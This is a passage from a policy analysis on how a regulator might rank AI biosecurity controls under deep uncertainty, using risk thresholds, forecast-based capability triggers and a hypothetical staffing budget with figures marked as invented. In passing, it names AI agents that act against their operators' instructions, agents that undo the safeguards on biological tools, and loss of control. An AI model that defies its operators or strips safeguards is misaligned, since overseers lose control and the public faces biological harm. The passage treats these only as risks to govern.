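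Some of the uncertainty here is deep, meaning that decision-makers can't agree on the probabilities or list all the important outcomes. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* warns that neither scientists nor policymakers fully understand how capable frontier models are, or how much biological harm they might enable. Parry and colleagues' participants disagreed widely about the risk of a major outbreak. A quarter put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high.

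Averaging such estimates gives a single number but leaves out the disagreement. When a regulator can't tell which estimate is right, it is better to look for controls that do reasonably well across the whole range. If the expected loss from biology in the worked example were a tenth as large, the narrow control would prevent 0.25 per unit of cost, less than the general one. If it were ten times as large, the narrow control would prevent 25 per unit, far more than the general one.

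Pandemic preparation is a good candidate for priority. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks argues that defence against AI-enabled biological risk depends mainly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses. Vaccines, diagnostics and stockpiles would save lives in a natural outbreak even if AI never contributed to an attack. But they would do nothing about cyber attacks or AI agents that act against their operators' instructions, and some might not work against an entirely new virus.

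Deep uncertainty also gives supporters of general controls a fair argument, because a narrow control can't protect against a danger that nobody has identified. But they can't just assign a very large number to unforeseen harm. If they used 1,000 instead of 60, the general control would win almost any comparison, and no evidence could change the result. They should be able to say what kind of harm the number represents and why the control would reduce it. A duty to report incidents meets this standard fairly easily, because reports could reveal a danger early in any field. A cap on training computation is less convincing as protection against a small model with an unexpected skill.

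### Risk thresholds

The formula is little help in deciding how much risk is too much. A system could remain unacceptably dangerous even if no available safeguard seemed worth its cost. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines a tool that other industries use to make this decision, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. In US aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

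Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds based on training compute, capabilities, and risk. They would use compute only as a first filter. Capabilities are a closer guide to risk than compute is, and are easier to test than risk itself, so they are suitable triggers for safeguards. Risk estimates measure what people care about but are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

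The forecasts by Parry and colleagues are detailed enough to show how this might work:

1. A regulator decides that AI may add no more than 0.3 percentage points to the annual chance of a major human-caused outbreak. This number is invented.
2. It asks how test results relate to that risk. The median forecast was 0.3% if about 5% of novices with AI completed the laboratory tasks in a future trial, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did.
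3. On a straight line between the first two points, the risk reaches 0.6% when 20% of novices succeed.
4. The regulator therefore requires stronger safeguards once a trial finds that 20% of novices succeed with a model's help.

The 20% figure is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it, so it should inform the decision, not determine it automatically. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, which is a reason to have someone outside the company make them. They see regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

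Whether a risk counts as acceptable can depend on how the threshold is worded. In the UK nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths a year, spread over about 8 billion people, come to an annual risk of less than two in a million per person, which is close to broadly acceptable by the nuclear standard. Yet he notes that the added harm would count as severe under OpenAI's framework, which sets the threshold at $100 billion. A limit on each person's risk makes sense for a local accident but can miss a small chance of killing millions of people at once, so a regulator concerned with catastrophes should also limit the chance of very large events.

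This approach works less well for specialised biological models, because compute is a poor first filter for them and a trial with novices would not show how much the models help experts.

### When to change the order

Any ranking made in 2026 could be wrong by 2027, so a regulator should decide in advance which findings would change it. The triggers below follow from the evidence and the worked example, but their exact levels are debatable.

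| Finding | Where attention should move |
|---|---|
| A repeat of the laboratory trial finds that at least 20% of novices succeed with AI | Biological safeguards on general-purpose models, and DNA screening |
| A specialised model accurately predicts how well human viruses spread | Models of that kind, and the data they learned from |
| Tests show that agents remove more than half the effect of a tool's safeguards | The agents |
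| Feedback strength in AI research rises above one | Developers' internal use of agents |
| Open-weight models match a dangerous skill that companies had restricted | Bottlenecks, detection and response |

Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" in biology. Waiting until they are crossed would be a mistake, because some safeguards take years to build. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to prepare and the share of novices who succeed doubles every year. To have the safeguard ready when that share reaches 20%, the regulator would have to start when the share is 5%, which is about what the 2025 trial found.

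Doubling is only an assumption, and the forecasters in the follow-up survey expected far slower progress, with 7% of novices succeeding in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. If they are right, the regulator has several years to act. But AI passed the virology test years earlier than forecasters expected, and it helped novices in the laboratory less than they expected. A regulator can't know whether it is now overestimating or underestimating progress, so it should repeat the laboratory trial regularly with new models. The expense would be small compared with the harm of acting several years too early or too late.

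### One regulator's budget

A hypothetical national regulator has 30 technical staff, in a country that has just made DNA screening mandatory. It is considering five controls, and its analysts have estimated how much harm each would prevent in a year. The numbers are again invented, and for simplicity, the estimates already account for how much each control would hinder useful research.

| Option | Staff needed | Harm prevented | Per member of staff |
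|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the DNA companies' screening | 8 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Check security, agent monitoring and incident reports at frontier developers | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Review the highest-risk biological tools before release | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| License frontier research agents | 26 | 24 | 0.9 |
| Review every new biological model | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |

The regulator should start at the top of the list. The first three options need 23 staff and prevent 43 units of harm, while a licence for research agents would need 26 staff and prevent 24 units. The remaining seven staff can't run either of the larger programmes, but they could repeat the laboratory trial, test whether agents undo the safeguards on biological tools, and monitor the other triggers.

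Suppose they find that agents undo nine tenths of the benefit of reviewing biological tools, reducing it from 5 units to 0.5. The five staff who do the reviews would then be more useful checking the agents' developers. The DNA audits would still prevent 20 units, because the finding concerns safeguards inside models, so the regulator would keep the eight people working on them.

A worrying discovery about loss of control could change the plan much more. If the licence would prevent 44 units instead of 24, it would prevent about 1.7 per member of staff, still less than the top two options. But it would also prevent slightly more in total than the whole package of three, and the regulator wouldn't have enough staff for both. When a large control can't be divided, the regulator should compare complete plans as well as individual scores, because adopting that control means giving up everything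 it would replace. The regulator might also ask for money to hire one more person, which would let it run both the licence, with 26 staff, and the check on frontier developers, if the check could be done with five.

The staff numbers don't determine how strict the rules should be. The regulator might send its first auditors to the DNA companies and still impose its toughest requirements on the developers of research agents, because those agents could do irreversible damage in more ways. For example, it could require those developers to keep a new agent inside the company until outside experts had examined its security, but give a DNA company that failed an audit a month to fix its software.
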